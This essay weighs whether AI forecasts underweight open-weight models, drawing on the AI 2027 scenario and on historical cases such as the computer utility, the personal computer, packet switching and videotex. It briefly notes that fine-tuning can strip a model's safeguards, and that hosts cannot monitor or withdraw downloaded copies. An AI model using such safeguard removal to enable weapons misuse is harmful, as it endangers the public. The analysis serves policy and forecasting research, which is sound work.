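# Do AI forecasts underweight the spread of AI through open models and their developers?

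## What the question asks and what would answer it

AI forecasters estimate when AI systems will reach given levels of ability and what will follow. Many of them watch a handful of companies, the frontier labs, which train models at or near the highest capability and mostly sell access to them as a service. Other developers publish their trained models for anyone to download, and hobbyists, academics and firms of every size adapt those models, shrink them and build products on them. Critics hold that forecasters give too little weight to these developers and users. They compare the forecasters to planners in computing and telephony who expected centralized services and got the personal computer and the internet instead.

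*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the dispute. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain starts selling a model named Agent-3-mini in July 2027. An outside evaluator trains the model further on biological weapons data and finds that it can then give amateurs detailed instructions for making a weapon. The government in the story believes that terrorists with the model's files would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. Without the files, they can do little with the model, because it runs on OpenBrain's servers and is hard to trick.

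But if downloadable models trail the best closed ones by some months or a year, then at some point in 2028 somebody can offer a model of about the same power to anyone with an internet connection. Dickson (2025) asked Kokotajlo how a capability can be terrifying in one year and not worth mentioning in the next, in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, a LessWrong post about the absence of open models from such scenarios. Kokotajlo replied below the post, without claiming much confidence, that a minor lab might well release such a model in 2028. But by then far stronger systems would be at work in the economy and the military, and they would probably catch anyone who tried to build a weapon with it. When progress is that fast, Kokotajlo wrote, a year is so long that "it means irrelevance". Dickson and Kokotajlo disagree about how much an old capability matters once a newer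 one exists, not about the lag.

### How developers make and release a model

A model of this kind is a neural network, essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model is developed in stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds in billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers. Next, the developer builds a product around the model, with a chat window, filters and access to the web, and decides what to release and to whom. A leading model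 costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but its weights are a file that can be copied for almost nothing.

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host, which runs the model and returns its answers. Some developers also let customers adapt a closed model, but customers can't download it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists what that requires in practice: the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input.

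People often call open-weight models open source, which is mostly wrong. Open-source software normally comes with the means to rebuild it, but many developers of open-weight models withhold their training data and code, so outsiders cannot reproduce the models from scratch, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out. Some developers also attach licence conditions, with uncertain effect. Meta's terms forbade military use of its models, but they were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway. The weights matter more to a forecaster than the label, because anyone who has them can run and change the model.

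In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) list five things that set downloadable models apart. More people have access to them, users can customize them more deeply, users can adapt and run them on their own machines, developers can't take them back, and developers can't monitor how people use them. A hospital can use such a model on records that may not leave the building, and speakers of a language too small to interest a large company can fine-tune one for themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists both kinds of use as benefits, along with work in places that lack a reliable connection.

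The worry is that the developer loses control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do about abuse: limit the rate of requests, detect odd patterns, cut off a customer, update a safeguard, or withdraw the model. None of this works on a copy that someone has already downloaded, so Agent-3-mini's safety depends on its staying on a host's servers. Public repositories can take a file down, which deters casual seekers, but Bengio and colleagues note that a motivated one can still find a copy elsewhere.

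### What people do with the weights

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, is usually the cheapest way to change a model. In Bengio and colleagues' example, someone who wants help with medical scans can train a general model on a large collection of radiological images. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's safeguards if the new data consist of harmful requests and compliant answers.

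Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 training its V3 model on reasoning outputs from its R1 model, not counting V3's original pre-training. Because distillation needs a stronger teacher, it cannot by itself advance the frontier. But the teacher can be a closed model whose answers anyone can buy, so distillation can bring frontier capabilities to open models. It overlaps with fine-tuning, since developers often distill by fine-tuning a student on a teacher's answers. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) explains that a fine-tuned model costs as much to run as it did before, while a distilled student can have any design and is typically much smaller and cheaper to run.

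Quantization makes a model fit on cheaper hardware by storing its parameters at lower precision. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes of memory, more than an ordinary desktop computer has. At 4 bits it needs 35 gigabytes. Lower precision can reduce the model's ability, and the user has to find out by how much. In *Density Field State Space Models* (2026), a lone researcher reduced 16-bit parameters to a single bit and added a small correction. The model shrank by a factor of 9.7, and the work took six hours on one data-center chip.

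A harness is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, without changing the model's weights. The model proposes a step, and the harness carries it out, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. Manus, a popular AI agent, searches the web, writes software and makes online purchases this way. Outsiders can also build a harness around a closed model, as long as the host allows it.

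### The lab-centered forecast

The main variables in a lab-centered forecast are the compute (computing power), models and decisions of a few frontier labs. Many of these forecasters estimate how much compute the leading company will devote to training in a given year, *C*, and how efficiently its methods turn compute into ability, *S*. The product is "effective compute", *E* = *C* × *S*. If the company quadruples its compute and its researchers triple the efficiency of its methods, effective compute rises twelvefold. The forecasters then estimate how much effective compute a given ability requires and find the year in which the company will reach that amount. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra used this method to arrive at a median date of 2050 for AI that could transform the economy. Later modelers added a feedback loop in which AI does part of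 the research and so speeds up the growth of *S*.

Spending on compute goes in, and the ability of one company's best model comes out. Everyone else, if they appear at all, appears as a delayed copy. Write *F*(*t*) for the capability of the best closed model at time *t*, and *L* for the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching the same level. Open capability is then

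*O*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − *L*).

There are good reasons for this. Training at the frontier is so expensive that few can attempt it, and a forecaster who wants to know when some ability will first exist needs only *F*. Open models then matter only if they overtake the leader, or if inventions made with them speed the leader up. Adding detail also has drawbacks. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters where the AI Futures Project's model has 33, and its author complains that changing just one of those 33 could move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2049. Including hobbyists and small firms would add more parameters, based on worse data.

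Forecasts of consequences, however, should include *O*(*t*) even if it never catches up, because whether a capability does harm or puts people out of work depends on who has it. Forecasters can include it. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has two main variables, one of which is whether a single dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. That is not quite a variable for open weights, but it can accommodate them.

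### Four ways to underweight the open ecosystem

The open ecosystem consists of open-weight models and the people and tools that adapt, compress, host and build on them. The simplest way for a forecast to underweight it is to leave it out. Reading the text and equations can reveal an omission, but not whether it matters, since forecasters may have considered open models and decided they weren't worth including. Kokotajlo told Dickson that the *AI 2027* team had thought about open models a little and, with very limited space, had not found them worth discussing. A better test is to add the open ecosystem to the forecast and see whether its dates or outcomes change. The omission was an error if they do, and otherwise only an editorial choice.

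A forecaster may also include open models but get the lag, *L*, wrong. One can check this by comparing a dated prediction with what happened. Only an overestimate of *L* supports the critics, because a forecaster who underestimates it gives open models too much weight. *L* also depends on what is measured. *Open-weight models*, a running list of measurements by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the lag at four months on a general index and six to seven in cyber capabilities, while *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. A prediction can therefore be tested only against a lag measured in the same way.

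Dickson accuses Kokotajlo of misjudging what lagging models can do, a mistake a forecaster can make even with the lag exactly right. A comment on *How far behind are open models?* argues that some effects depend on an absolute threshold, because a model that is good enough for a certain job stays good enough when a better one appears. It may even matter more by then, since the price of a task drops steeply once a freely licensed model can do it. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, describes this price drop and adds that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Other effects depend on who is ahead, since an attacker with last year's model may face defenders with this year's.

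Documented cases would support the critics if an open model months behind the frontier had done what forecasters expected only frontier models to do, or had caused harm at a time when forecasters expected defenses to be ready. The evidence would count against the critics if buyers kept paying for the newest model when a free one was available, and if defenses built before open models caught up worked. For misuse, the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow.

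The last charge is that forecasters miss edge innovation, meaning invention by users, hobbyists, small firms and academics rather than by the operator or supplier at the center. The formula above leaves this out, because a delayed copy contains nothing that the original lacked. Who finds better algorithms could matter a lot, since Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves credit such algorithms with about half of current AI progress. A reader of Dickson's post offers DeepScaleR as an example of cheap outside work, a small model that a $4,500 fine-tune made competitive with frontier models, but only at high-school mathematics. Yet the same reader says "everyone cloned" the underlying method within a few months, which makes the example look more like quick copying than invention.

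Answering the question would require tracing widely used techniques back to whoever had them first. Important methods that the labs adopted from outside would support the critics, but outsiders' rediscoveries of what the labs already knew would not. Because the labs publish little about their methods, a lab may already have known about a technique that looks like an outsider's breakthrough.

### Availability and use

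Diffusion requires a capability to be both available, meaning that people can obtain it, and in use, meaning that they do something with it. To use a capability they can obtain, people also need hardware, skill, money and a motive, and for a biological weapon they need a laboratory. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online community that runs models locally, cites earlier work by Widder and colleagues, according to which even the most open models remained inaccessible without data-center-scale computing.

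Availability is also much easier to observe than use, because it starts on a known date, when the developer uploads the file. The developer of a downloadable model cannot see what people do with it, which makes open weights both worrying and hard to study. Download counts are a poor substitute for a record of use. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, were general-purpose advanced models less than a year old. Özcan and colleagues take this as a sign of quick diffusion. They may be right, but a single download can come from a student trying out the model, an automated test that fetches the file every night, or a company about to serve a million customers from one copy.

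A forecaster could correctly predict the month when open weights matching the 2027 frontier will appear and still be badly wrong about 2028, by assuming that everyone who can get the weights will use them or that hardly anyone will. Kokotajlo's case rests partly on a guess that hardly anyone will. *AI 2027* has no engineered pandemic before 2028 because, Kokotajlo told Dickson, open models would be too weak to do the work alone and few groups want to do it. Kokotajlo said this view would change with evidence of about ten groups that would love to build a pandemic virus and lack only the know-how a language model could supply.

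## Forecasts of the computer utility and the arrival of the personal computer

The critics' precedent begins in the early 1960s, when most people who used a computer never touched one. They handed in punched cards and came back later for a printout. Time-sharing removed the wait by switching the computer among many people's programs so fast that each person, typing at a terminal connected by telephone line, seemed to have the whole machine. According to History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing*, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) first demonstrated such a system in November 1961. Companies soon saw that they could sell this service. When General Electric (GE) and Control Data launched systems that could link as many as 500 customers to one machine, Time magazine reported that most small and medium-sized firms still found computers too expensive.

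### Computing sold like electricity

In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, an essay for The Atlantic, Greenberger (1964), who taught management at MIT, expected "information utilities" to sell computing by wire to homes, shops and factories. Shops would check a customer's credit from a terminal, families would order from catalogues at home, and a computer would replace the specialists on the floor of the stock exchange. Greenberger compared the computer with the power station. Three cents would keep a large light bulb burning all night or pay for about 30,000 additions on a large computer, and the price of computing was falling while electricity rates had barely moved in twenty years. Greenberger wrote that, barring unforeseen obstacles, such a service might be "as commonplace by 2000 AD as telephone service is today."

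Greenberger also expected the business to be highly concentrated, either as a monopoly regulated by the government or as an industry dominated by one or two giant firms. Computation can't be stored, so a utility must own enough machines to meet demand in its busiest hour. It must also write the enormous programs that manage how customers share those machines.

The essay is more careful than its reputation suggests. Greenberger warned that the overhead of sharing could make the real cost of computing several times the apparent cost. He also noted a flaw in the analogy with electricity. Electricity is useful because of the appliances people plug into it, each with its function built in, whereas a computer did nearly everything itself and used the terminal only for input and output. Greenberger thought special-purpose terminals would narrow this difference but doubted it would ever disappear.

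Douglas Parkhill, a Canadian technologist, developed the idea in a 1966 book, *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*. History of Information's *Douglas Parkhill Issues a Predictive Discussion of the Features of Cloud Computing* credits him with foreseeing a supply of computing that grows with demand and seems unlimited to the customer. Also in 1966, Manley Irwin, an economist who had worked for the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data centers would sell computing power to the public within a decade. Irwin also collected industry projections. GE believed that 75% of all computers would be capable of time-sharing by 1970, and Business Week expected sales of time-shared services to grow from $20 million to $2.5 billion in five years.

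Irwin did not expect a monopoly, largely because of the cost of telephone lines. Congress had heard testimony that a shared service could not compete with an on-site machine for customers more than 75 to 100 miles away. Irwin therefore reasoned that the utilities would be small and local unless lines became cheap enough to allow larger, more centralized ones.

In *The Manager and the Moron*, the management writer Peter Drucker (1967) accepted the comparison with electricity and agreed that the computer was the power station. But he wrote that the power station is "not where the money is", and that the money was in the appliances.

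### Grosch's law

The economic case for sharing rested on a rule of thumb by Herbert Grosch, an early computing specialist. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes Grosch's 1953 version. A multiplication on a desk calculator cost about four cents, and a big machine could do twenty-five for one cent. Grosch generalized that to do a calculation ten times as cheaply, one must do it a hundred times as fast. Turned around, this becomes

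*P* = *k* × *C*²,

where *P* is computing power, *C* is the cost of the system and *k* is a constant that depends on the technology of the day. A machine that costs twice as much does four times the work.

Suppose four firms each rent a small computer for $10,000 a month. A computer that rents for $20,000 can do the work of all four, so if they share it, each pays $5,000. A hundred such firms would need a machine with a hundred times the power of the small one, which would rent for only ten times as much, so each would pay $1,000. In general, when *n* equal firms pool their work, each pays 1/√*n* of what it would pay alone. Because the saving keeps growing with *n*, the argument leads to a few enormous plants.

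Measurements seemed to confirm Grosch's law or even to strengthen it. Kenneth Knight compared machines introduced in the same year and found that doubling the cost bought about six times the computing power for scientific work (an exponent of 2.5) and nine times for commercial work (an exponent of 3.1), according to Selwyn's 1970 MIT doctoral thesis, *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*. Selwyn added the costs that Knight had left out, such as staff, supplies and buildings, using records from 1,039 computer installations in the federal government. When the rent on the hardware doubled, total running costs rose by only about 70%. Under Grosch's law, an installation would then do four times the work for 1.7 times the money.

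Selwyn then examined data on nearly 10,000 computers in manufacturing firms and concluded that firms behaved as if large machines were economical, and that the best size might be larger than anything on sale. Yet most installed computers were fairly small. Managers wanted control of their own machine and worried about handing their data to an outsider, and moving programs written for one type of computer to another was expensive. Sharing also added costs, as the software for one time-sharing system might cost $6 million. Selwyn treated most of these obstacles as ones that better policy and technology could reduce.

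The evidence for the law was weaker than it looked. Knight assumed one rate of technical improvement for the whole period, and The Shape of Code reports that separate fits for each year do not come close to Grosch's figure. Grosch says in Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited* that the first plot, made on scrap paper in 1949 or 1950, mixed desk calculators with rumored machines whose prices were "the wildest kind of guesswork". Manufacturers then used the law to set prices, which made it partly self-fulfilling, since a study of prices would confirm it whatever the machines cost to build.

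### How the microprocessor broke the rule

In 1971 Intel began selling a microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip. Over the next two decades, small computers, which factories made in the largest numbers, became the cheapest source of computing.

Researchers saw Grosch's law fail between 1979 and 1987. In 1979, *Price/performance patterns of U. S. computer systems* described a split market, with predictable prices for large machines and erratic ones for small business computers, and called Grosch's law too oversimplified to mean anything. In 1985, *Grosch's law re-revisited* found that the law still held among machines of the same class but not between classes, so a large mainframe (a central computer shared by many users) might deliver more power per dollar than a smaller mainframe but less than a desktop machine. In 1987, *Economies of scale in computing* found constant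 returns, with twice the money buying twice the power. Under constant returns, four firms that share a machine save nothing on hardware and still have to pay for the telephone lines.

Small computers soon offered better value than mainframes. In *Mainframes won't benefit*, a letter to a trade magazine, Gordon Bell (1990) wrote that computers based on microprocessors offered 10 to 25 times as much performance for the money. Bell had an interest in the comparison, as chief scientist of a company that sold such computers, but the direction of the difference agrees with the academic studies.

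Bell explained the reversal more fully in *Future Computing Environments*, a 1993 consultants' report. He pointed out that manufacturers made only a few thousand mainframe processors a year, but hundreds of thousands or even tens of millions of a given microprocessor. As a rule of thumb, each doubling of the number produced cuts the unit cost by 10 to 20%. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, enough to bring the unit cost down to between 11% and 35% of its starting level. Computing still had economies of scale, but they now came from making many copies of a chip rather than from building a large machine.

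The same arithmetic applied to software. In Bell's example, a professional package costs $10 million a year to develop and maintain. The publisher spends a fifth of its revenue on that work, so the package has to bring in $50 million a year. The price has to be $50,000 with 1,000 customers a year, but can be $500 with 100,000. A program for a machine that millions of people own can therefore be both cheap and good, but mainframe owners can't buy such a program for their machines.

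Hardware was also a shrinking share of the total cost of computing, so Grosch's law mattered less even where it still held. *Centralized vs. decentralized computing* (King, 1984) cites an estimate by the software engineer Barry Boehm that hardware costs exceeded software costs seven to one in 1955, and that software costs would exceed hardware costs nine to one by 1985. Halving hardware costs would cut the total by 44% at the 1955 ratio and by 5% at the 1985 ratio.

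### What came from the edge

The microprocessor came from a chip company, but small firms and hobbyists did much of the work of turning it into a personal computer. In January 1975 the magazine Popular Electronics put the Altair 8800 on its cover, a kit that a small company in New Mexico sold for about $400. It had no keyboard or screen. Buyers formed clubs and swapped programs, and other small companies sold plug-in circuit boards that added what the machine lacked. Bill Gates and Paul Allen wrote a version of the programming language BASIC for the Altair and founded Microsoft.

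The Apple II, which followed in 1977, had eight slots for add-on cards, and Apple let outsiders make cards for them. Microsoft sold a card with a second processor that let the Apple II run many business programs written for other machines. The best-known addition was VisiCalc, a program released in 1979 by Dan Bricklin, a business student at Harvard, and Bob Frankston, a programmer. It was the first spreadsheet for personal computers, a grid in which changing one number updates every figure that depends on it. An accountant could try twenty versions of a budget in an afternoon. Many people bought an Apple II to run VisiCalc, which cost a small fraction of the computer's price.

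VisiCalc, the most famous reason for owning a computer, is a good example of edge innovation because neither Apple nor any mainframe maker had planned it. It is an imperfect example, though, because Frankston wrote much of the program on Multics, a time-sharing system at MIT, working at night when computer time was cheaper.

Departments in large organizations often bought small computers without permission. King describes a printer manufacturer whose managers were debating whether to spend $300,000 on new equipment for the central data processing department. An inquiry found that other departments had spent more than $1 million on small computers in the previous year without the data processing department's knowledge. Central planners can easily underestimate a trend when the spending is outside their own budget. But King did not think the departments were always saving money. The finance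 administrators at one university stopped using the campus computer center, bought a minicomputer (a mid-sized machine) and hired ten people to run it. Three years later they had two machines, a third on order and a staff of 40, and the campus center had grown as well.

IBM, which dominated the mainframe business, launched a personal computer in August 1981. It had an Intel processor, an operating system from Microsoft and slots for other companies' cards, and IBM published enough technical detail for outsiders to build on it. The forecast usually attributed to IBM is about 240,000 machines over five years. Industry sales estimates differ, but they show IBM passing that total by the end of 1983, less than halfway through the period. The claim that IBM later sold as many in a single month rests on the recollections of people who worked on the machine. IBM was the company best placed to know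 the market, and its forecast was clearly far too low. By 1981 it already accepted that people would buy their own computers, but it underestimated how many they would buy.

### Watson's five computers and Olsen's home computer

Popular accounts of the period tend to use two quotations, and neither is good evidence. In the first, Thomas Watson Sr. of IBM supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. No record of this from the time is known. IBM says people garbled a remark by Watson's son, who told shareholders in 1953 that IBM had shown plans for one model to some twenty organizations, expecting five orders, and had received eighteen.

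The line is also misleading about what experts thought. A 2004 study by Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho, summarized in the IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be*, reviewed published forecasts from the mid-1940s to 1964. It found that experts failed to foresee the importance of computers only before 1950. Their expectations then soared, but so did sales, which saved the forecasters from embarrassment. The believers in the computer utility, who belonged to this optimistic generation, expected computing to reach everyone but misjudged where the computers would be.

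Ken Olsen, the founder of Digital Equipment Corporation, is supposed to have said in 1977 that nobody had any reason to keep a computer at home. The quotation is probably close to his words, but it lacks context. Olsen later explained that he meant a central computer that would run the household, including the lights, not a personal computer. Digital was nevertheless late to enter the personal computer market, which is better evidence of Olsen's judgment than the quotation is.

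### Was the forecast wrong or early?

Shared computing was a real industry by 1966, when about 800 service bureaus, firms that sold computer time or processed other companies' data, took in some $650 million. Their revenue was growing by 40% a year, according to History of Computer Communications. Business Week put time-sharing, the interactive service Greenberger had in mind, at only $20 million. GE bet heavily on time-sharing. Its managers thought that within a couple of decades a company with its own computer would be as rare as one with its own power plant. In 1970 GE sold most of its computer business to Honeywell but kept its time-sharing division in the United States and Canada, turning down as much as $200 million for an operation that had never made a profit. Line charges were the main obstacle, as Irwin had predicted.

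Then the lines became cheap, and in 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and processing over the internet. Other large companies followed, and many firms stopped buying servers. Nicholas Carr, a business writer, had argued a little earlier in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The End of Corporate Computing* that companies would give up their data centers much as factories had given up their generators. In a discussion under Rough Type's *Cloud computing, circa 1965*, Carr judged that a plan by the telegraph company Western Union was closer to the modern cloud than to the time-sharing of its day. Parkhill's elastic supply is now an ordinary product, and a few very large firms dominate the business, much as Greenberger expected.

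The forecasts' accuracy depends on which part one tests. Irwin's forecast of a decade and GE's of a couple of decades were wrong, but Greenberger's date of 2000 holds up much better. By then about four in ten American households had an internet connection, roughly half the share that had a telephone in the early 1960s, and they used it for many of the things on Greenberger's list. However, they connected from personal computers, which had their own processors and programs. Cloud computing did not replace these machines, and people later began carrying phones with processors too.

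Calling the forecast "early" also understates a gap of thirty years. Between the Altair and Amazon's first rented servers, Microsoft and Intel became two of the most valuable companies in the world by supplying software and parts for personal computers, which the utility was supposed to make unnecessary. An investor who acted on the forecast in 1969 would have missed nearly all of this growth, and would have done better to follow Drucker's version, in which the money was in the appliances.

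Forecasters in 1964 could not have been expected to account for a chip that didn't exist until 1971, but those who wrote later had less excuse. King found that writers on the subject agreed almost unanimously until the late 1970s that centralizing computing saved money. By then, hobbyists had been building their own computers for several years. The writers relied on a measured regularity that had held, or seemed to hold, for two decades, and did not ask whether it would still hold if manufacturers changed how they made computers.

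Cloud computing did not bring back the large machine favored by Grosch's law. A modern data center consists of thousands of microprocessor-based computers, and The Shape of Code notes that its economies come from bulk discounts and from spreading fixed costs over many systems. In 1993, Bell had predicted a similar outcome, with cheap microprocessors replacing mainframes by the end of the century while central servers that looked rather like mainframes multiplied.

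## Telephone companies, official standards and the growth of the internet

In the early 1960s, AT&T had a monopoly on long-distance telephone service in the United States. Nobody could build the computer utility, or any other national network of computers, without its lines, so its engineers' beliefs about the future mattered more than any outside forecaster's.

### AT&T and packet switching

Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, wanted a communications network that could survive a nuclear attack. Baran told O'Neill (1990), in *An Interview with Paul Baran*, that he planned to connect every node, or switching point, to several neighbors instead of using a central switch. With about three times the minimum number of links, almost any node that survived an attack could still reach most of the other surviving nodes. A message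 would travel as digital blocks of 1,024 bits, and the nodes would route each block separately. Donald Davies, who had the same idea independently in Britain, called it packet switching. A telephone call, by contrast, ties up a circuit between the two callers for as long as it lasts.

AT&T's headquarters insisted that Baran's network could not work. Its engineers knew analog transmission, in which every link adds noise and distortion, so they never sent a call through more than five switches. Baran's packets might pass through many more, but a node can read a digital signal and send out a clean copy, so the noise doesn't build up. Digital specialists at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, understood this, but headquarters considered them impractical. Critics also objected that every node would need a huge computer, and Baran answered them by designing a small one on paper.

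AT&T had a commercial motive too. After one exasperating meeting, AT&T manager Jack Osterman told Baran that the network couldn't possibly work, and that AT&T would in any case not permit the "creation of a competitor to ourselves." Baran recalled this some 25 years later in an interview that doesn't include AT&T's side. Still, the remark fits a company that barred customers from attaching other firms' equipment to its lines.

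The Air Force wanted to go ahead despite AT&T's opposition, and an outside review in 1966 supported the project. Then the Pentagon's lawyers assigned the work to the new Defense Communications Agency, which had almost no digital expertise. Baran and a friend who influenced the funding decided that it was better to build no network than a botched one, which skeptics would have cited as proof that the idea was bad.

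In 1969 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened the ARPANET, the first packet-switched network, over lines leased from AT&T. Paul Baran knew how easily engineers misjudge a new technology. He had left one of the first computer companies in about 1950, after colleagues estimated over lunch that the whole market might be a dozen machines.

### The official standard

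By the mid-1970s the dispute had shifted from whether packet switching worked to what kind of packet network to build. IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies preferred "virtual circuits", in which the network sets up a path before any data flow, much as for a telephone call. Louis Pouzin, a French engineer, had designed an alternative called the datagram, in which each packet travels independently and the computers at the two ends keep track of the exchange.

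*The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) describes how an international group of researchers proposed a datagram standard in 1975 and the telephone companies' standards body rejected it as risky and untested. The group's chairman, Vint Cerf, went to work for ARPA, where he and Bob Kahn developed TCP/IP, the protocols (rules for exchanging data) that the internet still uses. Other members joined a new committee at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which in 1977 began work on a complete set of standards called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI).

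Within ten years nearly everyone in authority expected OSI to win. In 1985 the US National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move from TCP/IP, which the department had paid for, to OSI, and the department agreed. In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy only computers that complied with OSI, starting in August 1990. IBM, Digital and Honeywell invested heavily in OSI. General Motors wanted to use it to connect dozens of plants full of incompatible machines.

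These expectations were reasonable. The internet was a research network, and its managers kept commercial traffic off its subsidized backbone until 1992. Russell writes that OSI was "the only game in town" for a business that wanted to link different makes of computer.

But OSI had stalled by the early 1990s. Its committees were open to anyone, including companies with a reason to delay. One American delegate recalled that IBM's representatives played the others "like a violin." When computer and telephone engineers could not choose between datagrams and virtual circuits, they put both into the standard. Meanwhile, ARPA and the Defense Communications Agency had paid programmers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems. On 1 January 1983, ARPA required its contractors to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection.

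*OSI*, Chiappa's (2013) mailing-list comment on Russell's article, gives more weight to this head start, since people join the network on which they can reach the most others. Price probably mattered too. According to PC Gamer's *The internet as we know it emerged out of the protocol wars*, ISO charged a lot for paper copies of its standards, while the internet's were free online.

This case only partly supports critics of central planning. OSI's founders wanted to break the hold of IBM and the telephone monopolies, and their design connected computers as equals. A small group of contractors with one government funder developed TCP/IP. The forecasters erred by relying on endorsements and purchasing rules when they could have counted connections. The internet had about 1,000 host computers in 1984 and more than 100,000 in 1989.

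### Videotex in every home

Planners expected ordinary households to go online through videotex. A customer used a television or a special terminal to call a central computer, which sent back pages of text and simple graphics. The British Post Office, whose telephone business soon became British Telecom, launched the first public service, Prestel, in 1979. *The Viability of Viewdata as a Mass Medium* (Davenport, 2023) explains why the planners were so confident. About 93% of British households had a television, so most would need only an adaptor, which planners expected mass production to make cheap. They also expected each new user to attract more suppliers of information, who would attract more users.

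American forecasters were just as hopeful. In 1982 the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank, estimated in a study for the National Science Foundation that 40% of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century, according to The Technium, a blog by the writer Kevin Kelly. In 1988 an industry association expected half of all North Americans to be using videotex at least occasionally by 2000, a forecast cited in a survey of information services by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA (1988).

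| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prestel sets sold by 1979 (British Telecom) | 50,000 | 7,000 |
| Prestel customers by 1980 (various forecasters) | 100,000 | About 10,000 |
| Prestel sets sold by 1984 (its director's hope) | 1 million | About 24,000, of which 20,000 went to businesses |
| US households with two-way videotex by 2000 (Institute for the Future) | 40% | Almost none, but about 40% had the internet |
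| North Americans using videotex by 2000 (industry association) | 50% | Almost none, but about half of American adults used the internet |

The long-range forecasts were very accurate about how many people would be online but wrong about the system they would use. Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world* makes a similar point about the 1982 study. Its writers foresaw home working, personalized news, online banking and the loss of privacy, but they expected these to come about through a technology that few people now remember.

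The short-range forecasts failed mainly because they misjudged price and purpose. In 1981 a Prestel customer needed an adaptor for about £200 or a new television for at least £450. Customers also paid telephone charges, a subscription, a fee for computer time and, for some pages, up to 50 pence each. British Telecom commissioned a major market trial but began it only two months before the public launch. Prestel never had more than 90,000 subscribers, according to the Science Museum Group's *Deccafax Viewdata Terminal Model VP1, 1979-1994*.

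American newspaper companies did no better. Knight-Ridder opened a service called Viewtron in Florida in 1983, with terminals from AT&T that cost at least $600, and closed it in 1986 after spending more than $50 million, according to Poynter (2003). The special terminal had kept customers away. In Viewtron's last six months, its subscribers increased from about 3,000 to more than 20,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service* (1986). Nearly all the new subscribers must have been owners of personal computers, because NTIA counts about 17,000 subscribers around the country who used their own computers to receive a version without graphics.

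Times Mirror's Gateway service in California lost about 60% of its subscribers every month. Its former managing editor called it "about as interactive as a Renaissance fresco" in AJR's *The Videotex Debacle* (1994). Subscribers had asked for personal contact with experts, but Gateway gave them restaurant reviews and encyclopedia articles.

The services that survived let customers talk to each other. On GEnie, which General Electric built on its old time-sharing business, the most popular feature was a bulletin board for owners of Apple's Macintosh. By 1988 there were also about 30,000 independent bulletin boards that anyone with a computer and a modem could dial. About 83 million American households had telephones at the time, and consumer videotex had about a million subscribers, all of whom used personal computers. NTIA nevertheless concluded that ordinary households were unlikely to buy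 computers. It wanted Congress to let the local telephone companies offer information services and make a cheap terminal. By 2000 about half of American households owned a computer.

### Paid information services before the web

In 1989 IBM published the results of 18 months of discussions about the future of computing among 20 members of its research division. They expected a worldwide information utility, which they compared to videotex. Established companies would hold the information in central databases and charge customers for each request, and the network would have to be as dependable as the telephone. Businesses would sign up first, and households would probably sign up last because the service would be expensive and nobody was sure what households needed it for. In 1993 AT&T released a film with a similar outlook, in which drivers paid tolls without stopping and people read books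 on computers.

Many of these predictions came true. IBM's researchers expected travel agents to lose business and worthless information to multiply. They also described links from a citation to the cited document, wherever it was stored. Also in 1989, Tim Berners-Lee of CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, proposed a system of linked documents that became the World Wide Web. The Web ran on the internet, which was cheap and far less dependable than the telephone. Anyone with a connected computer could publish on the Web without a contract, and most publishers charged nothing.

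Both companies had projected their existing businesses into the future, but that can't be the whole explanation, because CompuServe and America Online also sold access to central collections of information and had no telephone network or mainframe business to protect.

### Technology, uses and control

Of the forecasters in these four cases, only AT&T's managers in the 1960s were badly wrong about whether a technology could work. OSI's backers were right that packet networks would connect every make of computer, and the videotex forecasters were right that people would shop, bank and read the news on a screen. The companies that ran videotex services misjudged its uses more than the think tanks did, because they treated customers as readers when many wanted to write.

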